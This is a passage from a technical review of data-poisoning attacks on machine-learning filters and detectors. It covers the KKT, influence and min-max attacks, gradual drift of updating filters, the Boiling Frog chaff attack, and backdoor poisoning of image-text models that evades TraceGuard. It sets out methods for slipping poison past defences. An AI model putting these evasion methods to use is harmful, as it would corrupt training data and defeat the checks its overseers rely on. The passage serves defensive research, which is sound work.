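Other recent filters have not been tested this way. *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz, 2026) studies a malware detector that retrains on a feed of new files. The attacker disguised malware by adding a few entries from harmless programs, and the files entered the training data labelled "benign". With poison making up 2.85% of the data, the share of malware that the detector caught fell from 94.7% to 86.0%. The paper's filter uses three models, each examining a different aspect of a file, and admits a file only if all three agree.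 It removed 95.6% of the most heavily modified poison and kept 84.5% of the clean files. The lightest modifications did the most damage, so the removal rate for heavy ones may overstate the protection.

All three models learned from a separate partition of the data that the attacker could not tamper with. The model based on file structure caught 94.2% of the poison by itself, while the other two caught 25.0% and 18.4%. An attacker who could corrupt the structural model's training data might therefore disable most of the filter. Neural network defences that rely on a small clean reference set have a similar weakness, and *SAGE* cites tests in which poisoning less than 1% of that set broke five of them.

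## Filters fitted to the same data they must clean

An attacker who corrupts a separate initialisation set can use points that would be useless for training, because the classifier never learns from them. Many defenders have no such set, so they collect one batch of clean and poisoned examples, fit the filter to all of it, discard the examples with the highest outlier scores and train on the rest. Poison in the batch can therefore shift the filter, but it must also pass the shifted filter to reach the model.

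The main studies of this case, from 2017 and 2018, used batch learners. They expressed the amount of poison as a percentage of the clean data, so 30% means 30 poisoned points for every 100 clean ones.

### A limit that covers every attack

Tests against known attacks can't rule out a cleverer one. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore looked for a limit on the loss that any attack could cause. For a fixed filter, they reasoned as follows:

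1. The trained model's loss on new data is close to its average loss on the clean training data.
2. Losses are never negative, so adding the loss on the poison can only raise the total.
3. The learner picks the model with the smallest total. The attacker wants poison that makes even this smallest total large.
4. The attacker would do at least as well by choosing the poison after seeing the model. The best choice would then be to put every poisoned point wherever the model's loss is highest among the examples the filter accepts.

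The result is the limit introduced earlier, which is a model's average loss on clean data plus the ratio of poisoned to clean points times the model's largest loss on any example the filter accepts. Every model gives a valid limit, and the smallest limit is the most informative.

Steinhardt and colleagues used an online learning algorithm to find a low limit on the damage an attack can do. In each round, the algorithm finds the example accepted by the filter on which the current model has the highest loss, then takes a gradient step on that example and the clean data together. The examples it collects also form an attack. If this attack does nearly as much damage as the limit allows, both are close to the true worst case. For convex losses and a fixed filter, the gap between the attack's damage and the limit shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. The gap was small on the MNIST images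 of 1s and 7s (MNIST-1-7) and on Dogfish, a set of dog and fish photographs. It remained wide on the Enron emails and IMDB reviews, partly because the limit was calculated without requiring word counts to be whole numbers.

The limit is only approximate. Step 1 needs enough data and a suitably regularised model, meaning one whose training penalises large weights. The limit may also fail if the filter is strict enough to remove important clean examples. Computing it requires clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend using it to compare filters at the design stage, not to certify a system in use.

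### Estimated averages instead of true ones

When the defender estimates the class averages from the mixed batch, the poison also changes which examples the filter accepts. With a fixed filter, the worst attack on a given model needs only one location for its poison. With estimated averages and a support vector machine, it may need up to four, two in each class. One of the two has positive hinge loss and influences the model, while the other has zero loss and only moves the class average. More locations would not help, because the attacker could move two points of the same kind in the same class to their midpoint without changing the class average or the total loss.

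Steinhardt and colleagues could solve this smaller problem with standard convex optimisation after randomly choosing how to divide the poison among the four locations. But they lost the guarantee that the attack and the limit converge, because mixing two attacks that each pass the filter fitted to their own data may produce an attack that fails the filter fitted to the mixture.

A combined centroid and slab filter was tested on two image datasets, MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish. When the filter used the true averages, none of the attacks tested pushed the error above 4% on either dataset, even with 30% poison. When it used averages estimated from the poisoned data, the error rose from 1% to 40% on MNIST-1-7 and from 1% to 22% on Dogfish. MNIST-1-7 was still safe when the poison was 5% or less.

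### How poison turns the slab

The successful attack on MNIST-1-7 put almost all the poisoned points in one place. These points shifted one class average and rotated the slab until they fell inside it, even though they lay well beyond the average of the opposite class.

The earlier example with 100 features shows how this can happen. Its two equally common classes have averages of +1 and −1 on the first feature, and every feature has a standard deviation of 0.3. With the true averages, a slab with a reach of 0.6 kept a support vector machine's error at or below 0.64%, however much poison the attacker added. Suppose the defender instead estimates the averages from a batch that is 30% poison, all of it labelled +1 and placed at one point, with −4 on the first feature, 1.29 on the second and zero on the rest.

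| Measurement | With true averages | With estimated averages |
|---|---|---|
| Slab score of the poison | 10 (the threshold is 1.2) | 0 |
| Distance from the poison to the positive average | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| Typical distance from a clean positive example to that average | 3.0 | 3.6 |

Of every 160 examples labelled +1, 60 are poison, so the estimated average moves 37.5% of the way from the clean average to the poison. This turns the line joining the two class averages by about 75 degrees, which puts it at right angles to the line from the clean positive average to the poison. The slab filter therefore can't separate the poison from the clean positive average. The centroid filter also scores the poison as more typical than most clean examples. If the defender uses either filter to discard the highest-scoring 5% of positive examples, every discarded example is clean. Ignoring the effect of discarding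 those clean examples, the trained model's error rises from about 0.04% to about 18%.

With 3% poison in the same class, the average moves less than 6% of the way towards the poison. The centroid filter prevents the attacker from compensating with a more distant point. If the filter accepts distances up to 3.5, the poison's maximum distance from the clean class average towards the other class grows from 0.6 to about 1.03, just past the midpoint. The model can fit such a point with a small weight on the second feature, and its error stays below 0.1%. The centroid filter alone gives little protection against reversal in 100 dimensions, but here it limits how far a small amount of poison can turn the slab.

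Protecting the averages perfectly would not always be enough. On IMDB, 3% poisoned data raised the error from 12% to 23% even when the filter used the true averages.

### Filters based on loss, singular values and neighbours

Koh and colleagues (2018; journal version 2022) tested whether other filters would do better. They tried the centroid and slab filters and three others that examine the batch in different ways.

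| Filter | What the defender estimates from the batch | Outlier score |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | A model trained on everything, without filtering | That model's loss on the example |
| Singular-value | A few directions that capture almost all of the variation | Length of the part of the example outside those directions |
| Nearest-neighbour | Nothing; the filter keeps the whole batch | Distance to the fifth-nearest example |

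For a linear model, the loss filter resembles the slab, but it learns the relevant direction instead of using the line between the class averages. The singular-value filter relies on clean data lying close to a low-dimensional subspace. It scores a point x by ‖x − ββᵀx‖, where the columns of β are the chosen directions.

These filters all flag examples that differ from the rest of the batch, so an attacker can avoid detection by making the poisoned examples resemble each other. Six copies of a poisoned point each have five neighbours at distance zero, so the nearest-neighbour filter gives them the lowest possible score, wherever that point lies. The detector for the water treatment plant had the same weakness.

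Clustering the poisoned points also helps an attacker get past the singular-value and loss filters. A cluster adds variation along its own direction, so the singular-value filter may treat that direction as normal. A model trained on the unfiltered batch reduces its total training loss more by fitting 100 poisoned points in one place than by fitting one isolated point. Its loss on the cluster can therefore be low, which lets the cluster through the loss filter.

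An attacker can cluster poisoned points without weakening the attack. Koh and colleagues proved that, against a two-class support vector machine or logistic regression model, an attacker who can produce a model with many different poisoned points can produce the same model with copies of just two points, one from each class. The theorem assumes a fixed filter whose accepted region is convex for each class, and it allows fractional numbers of copies.

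The argument is simplest for hinge loss. A poisoned point with positive loss contributes a gradient proportional to its feature vector, and a point with zero loss contributes nothing. The attacker can replace all the positive-loss points in one class with the same number of copies of their average without changing the total gradient. The average is inside the accepted region because that region is convex. A defender could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy.

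### Searching inside the accepted region

Clustering the poisoned points does not defeat the centroid and slab filters, because 3% poison barely moves an average if the centroid filter removes distant points. But this stability also lets an attacker calculate the filters from clean data, search for the most damaging points they accept, and expect the defender's version to accept those points too. Recalculating the filters during the search raised the error on Enron by only a few percentage points.

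Koh and colleagues developed three ways to carry out the search.

The influence attack improves the poisoned points step by step. It estimates how a small change to a poisoned point x would alter the trained model, and how that would alter the loss on test data:

change in test loss per unit change in x = −gᵀ H⁻¹ (∂²ℓ / ∂θ∂x)

Here g is the gradient of the test loss and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The attacker moves each point in the direction that increases the test loss, returns it to the accepted region if it has left, and repeats. This procedure is slow and can get stuck at a poor local solution.

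The KKT attack, named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions for an optimum, starts by choosing a target model. To find one that makes many errors but still fits the clean data fairly well, the attacker trains on the clean data plus some test examples with reversed labels. The attacker then looks for poison that makes training stop at this model. For a support vector machine, this requires

g_c + λθ* − ε₊x₊ + ε₋x₋ = 0

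where g_c is the average gradient of the clean loss at the target θ*, λ is the strength of regularisation, and ε₊ and ε₋ are the shares of poison at the two locations x₊ and x₋. If no accepted points satisfy the equation exactly, the attacker picks those that come closest. Knowing the target also helps against the loss filter, because the attacker can require the poison to have a low loss under that model.

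The min-max attack adapts the algorithm from the 2017 work. It repeatedly adds the accepted example with the highest loss under the current model, considering only examples with a low loss under the target model. This restriction let the attack get past all five filters, whereas without it the loss filter kept the error on Enron to 10.0%.

### What the attacks achieved

In the main experiments, each filter discarded 5% of each class, and the attacker could add up to 3% poison. Koh and colleagues tested the five filters one at a time and scored each attack by the lowest error it caused under any of them. The table shows these scores.

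| Dataset | Error without poison | Influence | KKT | Min-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | 3% | 18.3% | 22.5% | 23.7% |
| IMDB | 12% | Too slow to run | 27.8% | 29.2% |
| Dogfish | 1% | 8% | Not reported | Not reported |
| MNIST-1-7 | 0.7% | Little change | Not reported | Not reported |
| MNIST, all ten digits | 7.5% | Not reported | Not reported | 13.7% |

The attacker knew the test examples and the clean training data in advance, so these figures probably overstate what an outsider could do. But the attacks took little computation. The influence attack reached 17% error on Enron in 286 minutes with a graphics processor, and the KKT attack did so in 27 seconds on two processor cores.

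Some filters helped much more than others. Without the centroid filter, an attacker could place a poisoned point arbitrarily far away and change the model arbitrarily. The slab filter reduced the error by a few percentage points on every dataset, which mattered most on the images. When the influence attack could ignore the slab filter, 1% poison raised the error on MNIST-1-7 to 4%. The loss filter helped a little on Enron, mainly because rounding word counts to whole numbers sometimes gave a poisoned email a much higher loss than the attacker intended. Removing the singular-value and nearest-neighbour filters would have made no difference to the attacks.

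At 3% poison, the attacks worked almost entirely inside the region that a filter built from clean data would have accepted. Moving the filter becomes important when there is much more poison. With 30% poison on MNIST-1-7, an influence attack that ignored its own effect on the filter raised the error by 1.1 percentage points, while one that kept recalculating the filter raised it by 7.5. The specialised attack of 2017 raised it by 39 points, so the influence attack greatly underestimates the worst case when there is a lot of poison.

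### Why a little poison does so much harm

The damage on Enron, about 21 percentage points from 3% poison, depends on how classifiers learn. If a learner could directly minimise the number of training mistakes, 3% poison could raise the error on the clean training data by at most 3 points. This is because the clean model would make at most one extra mistake for each poisoned point, and any model chosen over it would make no more mistakes in total.

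Learners normally minimise hinge or logistic loss because minimising the number of mistakes is computationally hard. These losses have no upper limit, so the learner may misclassify several clean examples to avoid one very large loss on a poisoned one. Koh and colleagues suggest trying losses that level off, but these are not convex, and an attacker might be able to make the learner settle on a bad local solution.

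Koh and colleagues varied the strength of regularisation from a tenth to ten times the value the attacker had assumed. Under the centroid filter, stronger regularisation generally increased the error on Enron, even though it limits how much any single example can change the model. A strongly regularised model is less able to fit both the clean data and the poison, so fitting the poison reduces its accuracy on the clean data more.

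Weak regularisation was not a reliable defence either. At a tenth of the strength the attacker assumed, the influence attack caused less than 10% error, but the min-max attack still caused 22%. Stronger regularisation could also make the loss filter more effective, because the trained model then differed from the one the attacker had planned for. The best setting therefore depends on both the filter and the attack.

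### Why the attack is weaker in a stream

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri found that the concentrated attack was mostly ineffective against online learners. One likely reason is that each repeat of an example produces a smaller update. Another is that the poison needed to attack an online learner pushes in a different direction from the poison needed to attack a batch learner.

In a batch, the poison has to balance the pull of the clean data at the target model θ*. Near the clean model θ_c, this pull is roughly H(θ* − θ_c), where H now refers to the clean loss alone. Suppose the clean data pulls back 100 times as hard on a change to the first weight as on an equal change to the second. To shift both weights by the same amount, the poison must pull 100 times as hard on the first. At the end of a stream, no clean examples pull back, so the same poison would initially move the first weight 100 times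 as far as the second and miss the target. The simplistic attack suits a stream because it points straight at the target.

Processing each example only once does not protect a learner by itself. Koh and colleagues also attacked a learner that made a single pass of stochastic gradient descent over the Enron data. Their attacks remained effective under every filter except the loss filter, which reduced the damage considerably. The result was similar when the learner used logistic loss, even though the attacks were designed for hinge loss.

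These results are compatible if the single pass brought the model close to the one batch training would have produced. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri instead put all the poison at the end of the stream and used small learning rates, so their learner could not reach a balance between clean and poisoned data. An online learner may therefore be more vulnerable to batch attacks when poison is mixed evenly through a long stream.

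### Searching for what poisoned examples share

Koh and colleagues doubted that detecting unusual examples more accurately would solve the problem, because an attacker can often shift an average using only points that look plausible individually, as in the example with 100 features. A filter based on what the poisoned examples have in common might work better.

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) filters collections of images and text, and it has to find the poison using the same contaminated collection that it cleans. Its designers reason that a small amount of poison can teach a large model a false association only if many poisoned examples push the model in the same direction, so the repetition should leave traces even if every image and caption looks normal. Most of the attacks they studied are targeted or backdoor attacks on neural networks, so the results provide little evidence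 about overall accuracy in a linear classifier.

TraceGuard looks for these traces before training, using existing models that convert images and texts into vectors. It computes six features for each example. Several test whether examples with similar images also have similar texts, and the reverse. Others measure how common a phrase is and test whether deleting it would make a caption match the captions of similar images better. TraceGuard combines the features into five rankings and selects examples near the top of several. It then refines the selection, for instance by adding other examples that share an uncommon phrase. The defender doesn't need to know how much of the data is poisoned.

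Across 19 attack set-ups, TraceGuard removed on average 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean examples. In 13 of them, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time after training. But in an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, the success rate rose from 93% to 94% even though TraceGuard removed 91% of the poison. In a follow-up test, removing only the poison that TraceGuard had found left a success rate of 79%, while removing all the poison reduced it to 1.6%.

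### Attackers who know the filter

Li and colleagues also tested attackers with full knowledge of TraceGuard. These attackers could vary the wording of the poisoned texts, alter the images so that their neighbours looked more consistent, or do both. The success rates below are averages over three training runs.

| Attack | Change made to evade the filter | Success without filter | Poison removed | Success after filtering |
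|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP++ | None | 87% | 100% | 4% |
| BadCLIP++ | Four wordings | 87% | 100% | 9% |
| BadCLIP++ | Four wordings and altered images | 8% | 1% | 10% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | None | 26% | 100% | 2% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | Two wordings | 34% | 13% | 16% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | Eight wordings | 12% | 29% | 29% |

BadCLIP++ supports the idea behind the filter. Rewording didn't hide the attack, though it stayed strong, and the changes that did hide it left it barely working. Text-Guided Backdoor, an attack on a retrieval system, is a counterexample, because using two wordings instead of one hid most of the poison without clearly weakening the attack. This attack's success rate varied widely between training runs, so the rise from 12% to 29% in the last row is weak evidence that filtering made matters worse. The fall in the share of poison removed is much clearer.

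TraceGuard had trouble even without an adaptive attacker. Li and colleagues varied the amount of poison in BadCLIP++. At each of the four nonzero levels they tested below 5% of the collection, TraceGuard discarded 10% of the data but found none of the poison. At 20%, it found all the poison and cut the attack's success rate from 99% to 4%. A low poison share can thus help the attacker by leaving fewer similar examples for the filter to find, whereas with centroid and slab filters it helps the defender by keeping the averages stable.

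TraceGuard selects only one group of suspicious examples, so it can miss much of the poison when a collection contains two attacks. In one such collection, it removed all the poison from BadCLIP++ but only 5% of the poison from the other attack. It also discarded 5% to 10% of the examples in clean collections from a single source and 20% of those in a clean collection that mixed several sources. In the mixed collection, it removed 41% of the examples from one source and 6% of those from another, so filtering clean data this way may unintentionally change what the model learns about.

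## Filters that keep updating from accepted examples

A filter that keeps re-estimating what is normal can adapt to a changing data stream, but an attacker can also shift it gradually by sending only examples it accepts, without altering the initialisation set.

Kloft and Laskov (2010; journal version 2012) worked out how far and how fast such an attack can go. Their detector accepts points within a distance r of a centre c, and then updates c. A centroid filter that updates itself works the same way, with one centre for each class and r equal to the threshold τ. To get the filter to accept a point A, the attacker's best example to send is the point on the line from c to A at distance r from c.

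### When every accepted point is the attacker's

Suppose the centre is the average of every point accepted so far, starting from n clean ones. The first poisoned point moves the centre by r/(n + 1), the second by r/(n + 2), and so on. After i points, the centre has moved by

r/(n + 1) + r/(n + 2) + … + r/(n + i) ≤ r ln(1 + i/n)

To move it by D times r, the attacker needs about n(e^D − 1) points, a number that grows exponentially with the distance.

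A filter with a fixed memory instead gives each new point a weight of 1/n, however many came before, and reduces the weight of all older points. Each poisoned point then moves the centre by r/n, so i poisoned points move it by ir/n.

| How the filter computes its centre | Points to move it by r | By 2r | By 5r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing average, starting from 1,000 points | 1,700 | 6,400 | 147,000 |
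| Growing average, starting from 50 points | 90 | 320 | 7,400 |
| Fixed memory of 1,000 points | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |

The growing average protects the filter only if it already includes a lot of clean data. If it starts from 50 points, moving the filter the longest distance takes the attacker not much more effort than with a fixed memory of 1,000 points, and moving it shorter distances takes far less. The growing average also slows the filter's response to legitimate changes as much as to malicious ones, so the filter gradually loses the ability to follow the stream.

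Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, pointed out this drawback and also calculated what happens when the filter retrains only T times during the attack. Between two retrainings, all the poison has to lie within r of the old centre, so no retraining can move the centre by as much as r. The attacker does best by increasing the total number of points by the same factor each time, and needs at least

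n(1 − D/T)^(−T) − n

points. With n = 1,000 and ten retrainings, moving the centre by 5r takes about 1,023,000 points instead of 147,000.

A filter with a fixed memory has to choose which old point to drop. Dropping a random one leaves the attacker's average speed at r/n, and dropping the oldest is no safer. Kloft and Laskov also studied a filter that drops the stored point nearest to the new one, so a cluster of poison would mostly replace itself. To move the centre anyway, the attacker finds, for each stored point, the position farthest in the direction of A that is closer to that point than to any other stored point, and then sends the most effective of these. In simulations with 100 stored points, the centre moved at a steady speed, which rose with the number of features. In high dimensions, this filter was easier to move than one that fades out old data.

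### When honest points pull back

Attackers rarely control the whole stream. Let v be the attacker's share of all arriving points, and d the distance the centre has already moved. Each poisoned point pulls the centre forward by r/n. Honest points lie around the original centre on average, so each pulls it back by d/n. With a fixed memory, the expected movement per arriving point is

(v r − (1 − v) d) / n

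The two pulls cancel at d = vr/(1 − v), so the centre drifts no further than that, however long the attack lasts. With v = 10%, the limit is 0.11r. If n is 1,000, the centre covers 90% of that distance within about 2,600 arriving points, of which 260 are poisoned. Sending more points at the same poisoned share moves it little further. A growing average has the same limit but approaches it more slowly.

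Rearranging the formula shows that an attacker needs a share of D/(1 + D) to move the centre by D times r. In the earlier two-feature example, a centroid filter with τ = 0.8 entered the easy regime once the positive class average had moved by 0.2, a quarter of τ. Six poisoned points among 100 clean ones were enough in the initialisation set, where they could be up to 3 units long. Against an updating filter with a memory of 100, every point has to pass the filter first, so even an attacker with full control of the stream needs 25 points. According to the formula, an attacker who shares the stream with honest users needs to supply about 20% of the examples labelled +1. The true figure is about 17%, because the filter rejects some honest examples, which then don't affect the centre.

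### When the filter starts rejecting honest points

These rejections become more common as the centre moves. The filter first rejects clean points on the side the centre is moving away from, which would have moved it back the most.

Suppose honest points have a single, normally distributed feature and r is three standard deviations, so the filter at first rejects 0.27% of them. Combining the attacker's pull with the pull of the honest points that still pass gives the following limits for a filter with a long memory.

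| Attacker's share of arriving points | Limit if all honest points passed | Actual limit | Honest points rejected at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05r | 0.05r | 0.3% |
| 10% | 0.11r | 0.12r | 0.4% |
| 20% | 0.25r | 0.27r | 1.4% |
| 30% | 0.43r | 0.51r | 7% |
| 35% | 0.54r | None | Eventually all |

The backward pull is strongest when the centre has moved by about 0.7r. Farther out, rejections weaken the pull faster than distance strengthens it. An attacker with more than about 33% of the stream can push the centre past 0.7r, and the centre then never comes to rest. With a share of 35% and a memory of 1,000, the centre moves by 2r after about 16,500 points have arrived. By then almost no honest point passes the filter, and the centre moves about ten times as fast as it did at its slowest.

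The tipping point comes sooner when there are many features. In the earlier example with 100 features, clean points typically lie 3 from their class average and the filter's radius is 3.5, so a moderate shift in the filter leaves many of them outside. The tipping point is reached when about 24% of the examples with one label are poisoned.

Kloft and Laskov's remedy is to monitor the filter's false-positive rate, which is the share of honest points that it rejects. If the rate exceeds a cut-off α, the defender restores a saved safe version of the filter and switches off updating for a while. They prove that the expected drift then stays below

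r (v + α(1 − v)) / ((1 − v)(1 − α))

provided that honest points are distributed symmetrically around the original centre. With v = 10% and α = 0.5%, the limit is 0.117r, barely above the 0.111r that applies if the filter never rejects an honest point. In the one-feature example, the false-positive rate reaches 0.5% when the centre has moved by 0.13r, so the cut-off would also stop the attacker with a share of 35%, long before the tipping point.

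The defender has to know the false-positive rate, however, and the filter's decisions don't show which rejected points are honest. The overall rejection rate is a poor substitute because it also counts correctly rejected attacks, and accepted poison lowers it. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding back new data, for instance for 24 hours, until there is enough for a confident estimate. In experiments, they measured the rate on 500 requests known to be harmless, where 0.5% amounts to two or three requests. An attacker might also trigger the cut-off on purpose. The filter would then stop updating, so it would be accurate at first but increasingly out of date.

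### Tests on web requests

Kloft and Laskov tested their formulas on 2,950 harmless web requests recorded at a German research institute and 69 attacks of 20 types. They described each request by the three-byte sequences it contained. A poisoner has to turn the ideal feature vector back into a real request, which is hard to do exactly. Kloft and Laskov approximated the vector by joining pieces of ordinary requests, and suggested putting the result in a part of the request that web servers are supposed to ignore. The resulting requests can be conspicuously long.

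In the first test, the attacker controlled all new traffic, and the filter dropped the nearest of its 250 stored requests each time. The centre moved at about half the speed r/n, but the attacker never had to overwrite more than 35% of the stored requests before the filter accepted the chosen attack. This was enough because the attacks were only just outside the accepted region, typically 0.06r to 0.18r beyond its edge in a separate measurement.

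These distances also determine the share of traffic an attacker needs. For the 20 attack types, the formula gives shares between 5.5% and 15.2%. The highest share is for an exploit against a Microsoft web server. In a simulation, this attack failed when the attacker supplied 14% of the traffic and succeeded at 16%.

An attacker would need to spend a lot of money to supply 15% of the requests to a busy website, but might need only a single computer to do so on a quiet one. A limit on the attacker's share of requests therefore protects busy websites much better than quiet ones.

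### Gradual poisoning of a network monitor

In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) attacked a more complex detector that retrained every week. It monitored the backbone of Abilene, an American research network with 12 nodes, for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim with traffic. The network had 144 possible flows, one for each pairing of an origin node with a destination node, but the detector saw only the total traffic on each link, measured every five minutes.

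The detector used principal component analysis, which finds the few directions in which data varies most. Four directions captured most of the variation in Abilene's traffic. For each new measurement, the detector removed the part that lay along these directions and raised an alarm if the remainder, called the residual, was too large. It excluded flagged measurements from the next week's training data, so the same rule both raised alarms and filtered the data.

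An attacker who plans to flood a victim first sends harmless extra traffic, or chaff, along the same route. The chaff varies a lot, so the detector comes to treat variation along that route as normal. The later flood then leaves only a small residual. Nelson describes how an attacker who sees only the traffic entering at one node can choose the amount of chaff:

chaff = (max(0, traffic − α))^θ

Here α is usually the average traffic, and θ sets the strength of the attack. Adding chaff only when traffic is heavy raises the peaks, so it increases the variance more than a steady stream of chaff would.

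With clean training data, the detector missed 3.67% of the simulated floods. After one week of this chaff, enough to raise average traffic on the affected links by 10%, it missed 28%. An attacker who could see all present and future traffic on every link raised that to 38% with the same amount of chaff, so complete knowledge helped but was not necessary. Changing the alarm threshold did not solve the problem, and at 20% chaff the detector performed close to chance at every threshold.

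Rubinstein and colleagues then spread the attack over several weeks, a method they named Boiling Frog. When the attacker increased average traffic on the target's links by 5% a week, the detector missed 50% of floods after three weeks. At 15% a week, it missed more than 70%. An attacker with only one week had to raise traffic by about 18% to make the detector miss 50% of floods.

The detector's own filtering removed little of the chaff. With growth of 5% a week or less, it rejected about 5% throughout. With growth of 15%, it rejected much more in the first weeks, but after a month the accepted chaff had distorted the detector so much that its rejection rate fell to the same low level.

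These multi-week results come from simulated traffic that follows the same pattern every week. Rubinstein and colleagues had six months of real data, but it changed too much for the original detector to work consistently from one week to the next. They argue that simulated traffic makes the detector's task easier, because any lasting change must come from the attacker. The attack still succeeded, which is strong evidence against this detector, but the number of weeks needed on a real network could be quite different.

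### How ANTIDOTE limits the damage

ANTIDOTE, the defence Rubinstein and colleagues proposed, keeps the weekly retraining but changes how the detector measures variation. Variance squares every deviation, so a few very large values can dominate it. ANTIDOTE uses the median absolute deviation instead:

MAD = median of |rᵢ − median(r)|

Here, r₁, r₂ and so on are the positions of the measurements along a direction. An attacker must control half of the values to make the MAD arbitrarily large. No simple formula gives the directions with the largest MAD, so ANTIDOTE approximates them by testing a grid of angles and refining the best candidate.

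ANTIDOTE also changes the alarm threshold, because the original assumed that residuals follow a normal distribution, and large residuals were much more common in practice. It fits a distribution with heavier tails and again uses medians, so that poisoned data can't easily raise the threshold.

In the single-week attacks, ANTIDOTE missed about half as many floods as the original detector at any given level of chaff, and without poison it performed almost as well. It also rejected more of the chaff. But it still missed a substantial number of floods when there was a lot of chaff. Its protection against arbitrary changes applies to a single round of training and allows smaller shifts, which can add up when each week's filter selects the training data for the next.

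### A guarantee against an attacker who adapts

The formulas for drift apply to one type of filter and the best attack against it. Bose and colleagues' limit on the average long-run loss is more general and holds even if the attacker bases each poisoned example on the model's whole history.

They treat learning as a Markov decision process, a standard model of repeated decisions under uncertainty. It has four parts:

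- The state is the current model θ.
- The action is the poisoned example z that the attacker has ready, chosen from an allowed set.
- The next state is the model after one update, on z with probability v and on a random clean example otherwise.
- The attacker's reward is the model's loss.

An attacker who wants the highest average reward over an unlimited time can use one fixed rule that depends only on the current model. The model's distribution then settles into a steady state, where it stays the same from one step to the next. The worst attack is the one whose steady state has the highest average loss, and finding it means solving a linear programme with infinitely many variables.

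Every linear programme has a dual, a companion problem whose solutions are upper limits on the original. Here, each function λ of the model gives such a limit:

average loss ≤ the maximum, over all θ and all allowed z, of loss(θ) + E[λ(θ_new)] − λ(θ)

where E denotes the expected value over one update. The changes in λ average out to zero in the steady state. Under technical conditions, the best possible λ gives the exact worst case. Bose and colleagues use quadratic functions, for which they can compute a limit efficiently.

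### Applying the guarantee to an average

One of their two examples is estimating an average with the update θ_new = (1 − η)θ + ηz. With η = 1/n, this is the same rule as for the centre of a filter with a fixed memory. In the simplest case there is one feature, the true average is zero, and the attacker may send any z between −r and r. The loss is θ². If λ(θ) = nθ², its expected change over one update is close to 2θ(vz − θ), so the quantity to maximise is

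θ² + 2θ(vz − θ) = 2vzθ − θ²

Its largest value for a given z is (vz)², so the average squared error can't exceed (vr)², apart from a small term that shrinks as n grows. An attacker can nearly reach this limit by always sending r, which holds the estimate at about vr. With v = 10% and n = 1,000, the full calculation gives an average squared error of at most 0.011r², if clean points also lie within r of the true average. Always sending r produces an error of up to 0.0105r².

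Bose and colleagues also tested a defence that adds random noise to every update, with the shape of the noise tuned on ten related problems. On 50 new problems with 20 features each, it had significantly lower error than learning without a defence. However, noise can't reduce the worst-case error in this model, because the greatest future damage an attacker can do is a convex function of the current estimate, and averaging a convex function over zero-mean noise never lowers it. The benefit in the tests therefore probably depends on the attacker they used, which may not have been the strongest possible.

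### Applying it to a classifier

Their other example is a linear classifier with hinge loss and weight decay. If σ is the strength of the decay, the update is

θ_new = (1 − ση)θ + ηz, if θ·z ≤ 1

and otherwise the weights only decay. Every z has length at most 1, so the weights can never grow longer than 1/σ, and the maximum has to cover only a limited range of models. The condition θ·z ≤ 1 makes the calculation harder. Bose and colleagues treat poison that triggers an update separately from poison that doesn't, and take the worse result. For the clean examples, they replace the yes-or-no condition with a number between 0 and 1. This keeps the limit valid but can make it higher than the true worst case.

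Three attacks were tested on image classifiers. Two changed each poisoned example to increase the loss, one in a single large step and the other in several small steps. The third flipped the label of an ordinary example. All three stayed below the limit, as the theorem requires, but that doesn't show how close the limit is to the true worst case.

### When the allowed examples depend on the filter

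Both examples assume that the attacker's allowed set is fixed in advance. For the average, the set is a ball around the true mean, and for the classifier it contains all examples of length at most 1. This assumption holds for a fixed filter but not for one that updates, because each accepted example changes what the filter will accept next.

A guarantee for an updating filter would need to include the filter's centre in the state and let the allowed examples depend on that centre. If every honest point passes, the method still works. In the one-feature case, the attacker can send θ + r instead of r. Setting λ(θ) = nθ²/(1 − v) then limits the average squared drift to (vr/(1 − v))², which matches Kloft and Laskov's result. At v = 10%, the difference from a fixed filter is small. At v = 50%, a fixed filter limits the drift to half of r, while an updating one allows a drift of r.

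If the filter can reject honest points, no choice of λ gives a finite limit, even for a small v. The maximum covers every possible position of the centre, including those so far away that the filter rejects every honest point. From there, an attacker with 1% of the stream can move the centre as far as they like, since no accepted honest points pull it back. Such an attacker might need an extremely long time to get the centre that far, but the guarantee covers an unlimited time. The defender therefore needs another rule to keep the centre out of that region, such as Kloft and Laskov's cut-off or a fixed limit on how far the centre may move from its starting point. A fixed limit would also stop the filter from following honest changes that go beyond it.

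## Clean reference sets in defences for neural networks

A defender can keep an updating filter from drifting by checking it against examples known to be clean. Many defences for neural networks depend on such examples from the start. They use a reference set of usually 100 to 1,000 trusted examples, much as centroid and slab filters use class averages. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested how five defences that use the set in different ways perform when some of the trusted examples are poisoned.

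### How five defences use trusted examples

Zeng and colleagues tested four of the five on backdoor attacks. "Attack success" below is the share of images from other classes that the model assigns to the attacker's class when they carry the trigger.

The frequency detector screens training images with a classifier. The defender makes altered copies of trusted images, for instance by adding patches or noise, and trains the classifier to tell the copies from the originals by their frequency patterns.

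MNTD checks trained models for backdoors. The defender trains 256 models on the reference set and another 256 on versions of it with random backdoors, then trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart.

Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger by searching for a pattern that, when pasted onto trusted images, makes the model assign them to one particular class. The defender then pastes this pattern onto some of the trusted images, keeps their correct labels and fine-tunes the model on the set, so that it unlearns the association between the pattern and the class. I-BAU is similar but adds a pattern to fewer of the images.

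MW-Net reduces the influence of training examples with wrong labels. While the main model trains, a small second network assigns a weight to each example. MW-Net adjusts the second network so that the main model does better on the reference set.

### A few poisoned examples

The backdoor attack in these tests was BadNets, which pastes a small patch onto images and changes their labels to the attacker's class. For MW-Net, 20% of the training labels had random errors.

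| Defence | Reference set | Measure | Without the defence, or by guessing | With a clean set | Poisoned examples in the set | Result with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | 100 CIFAR-10 photographs | Poison caught | 50% | 99.95% | 1 | 3.11% |
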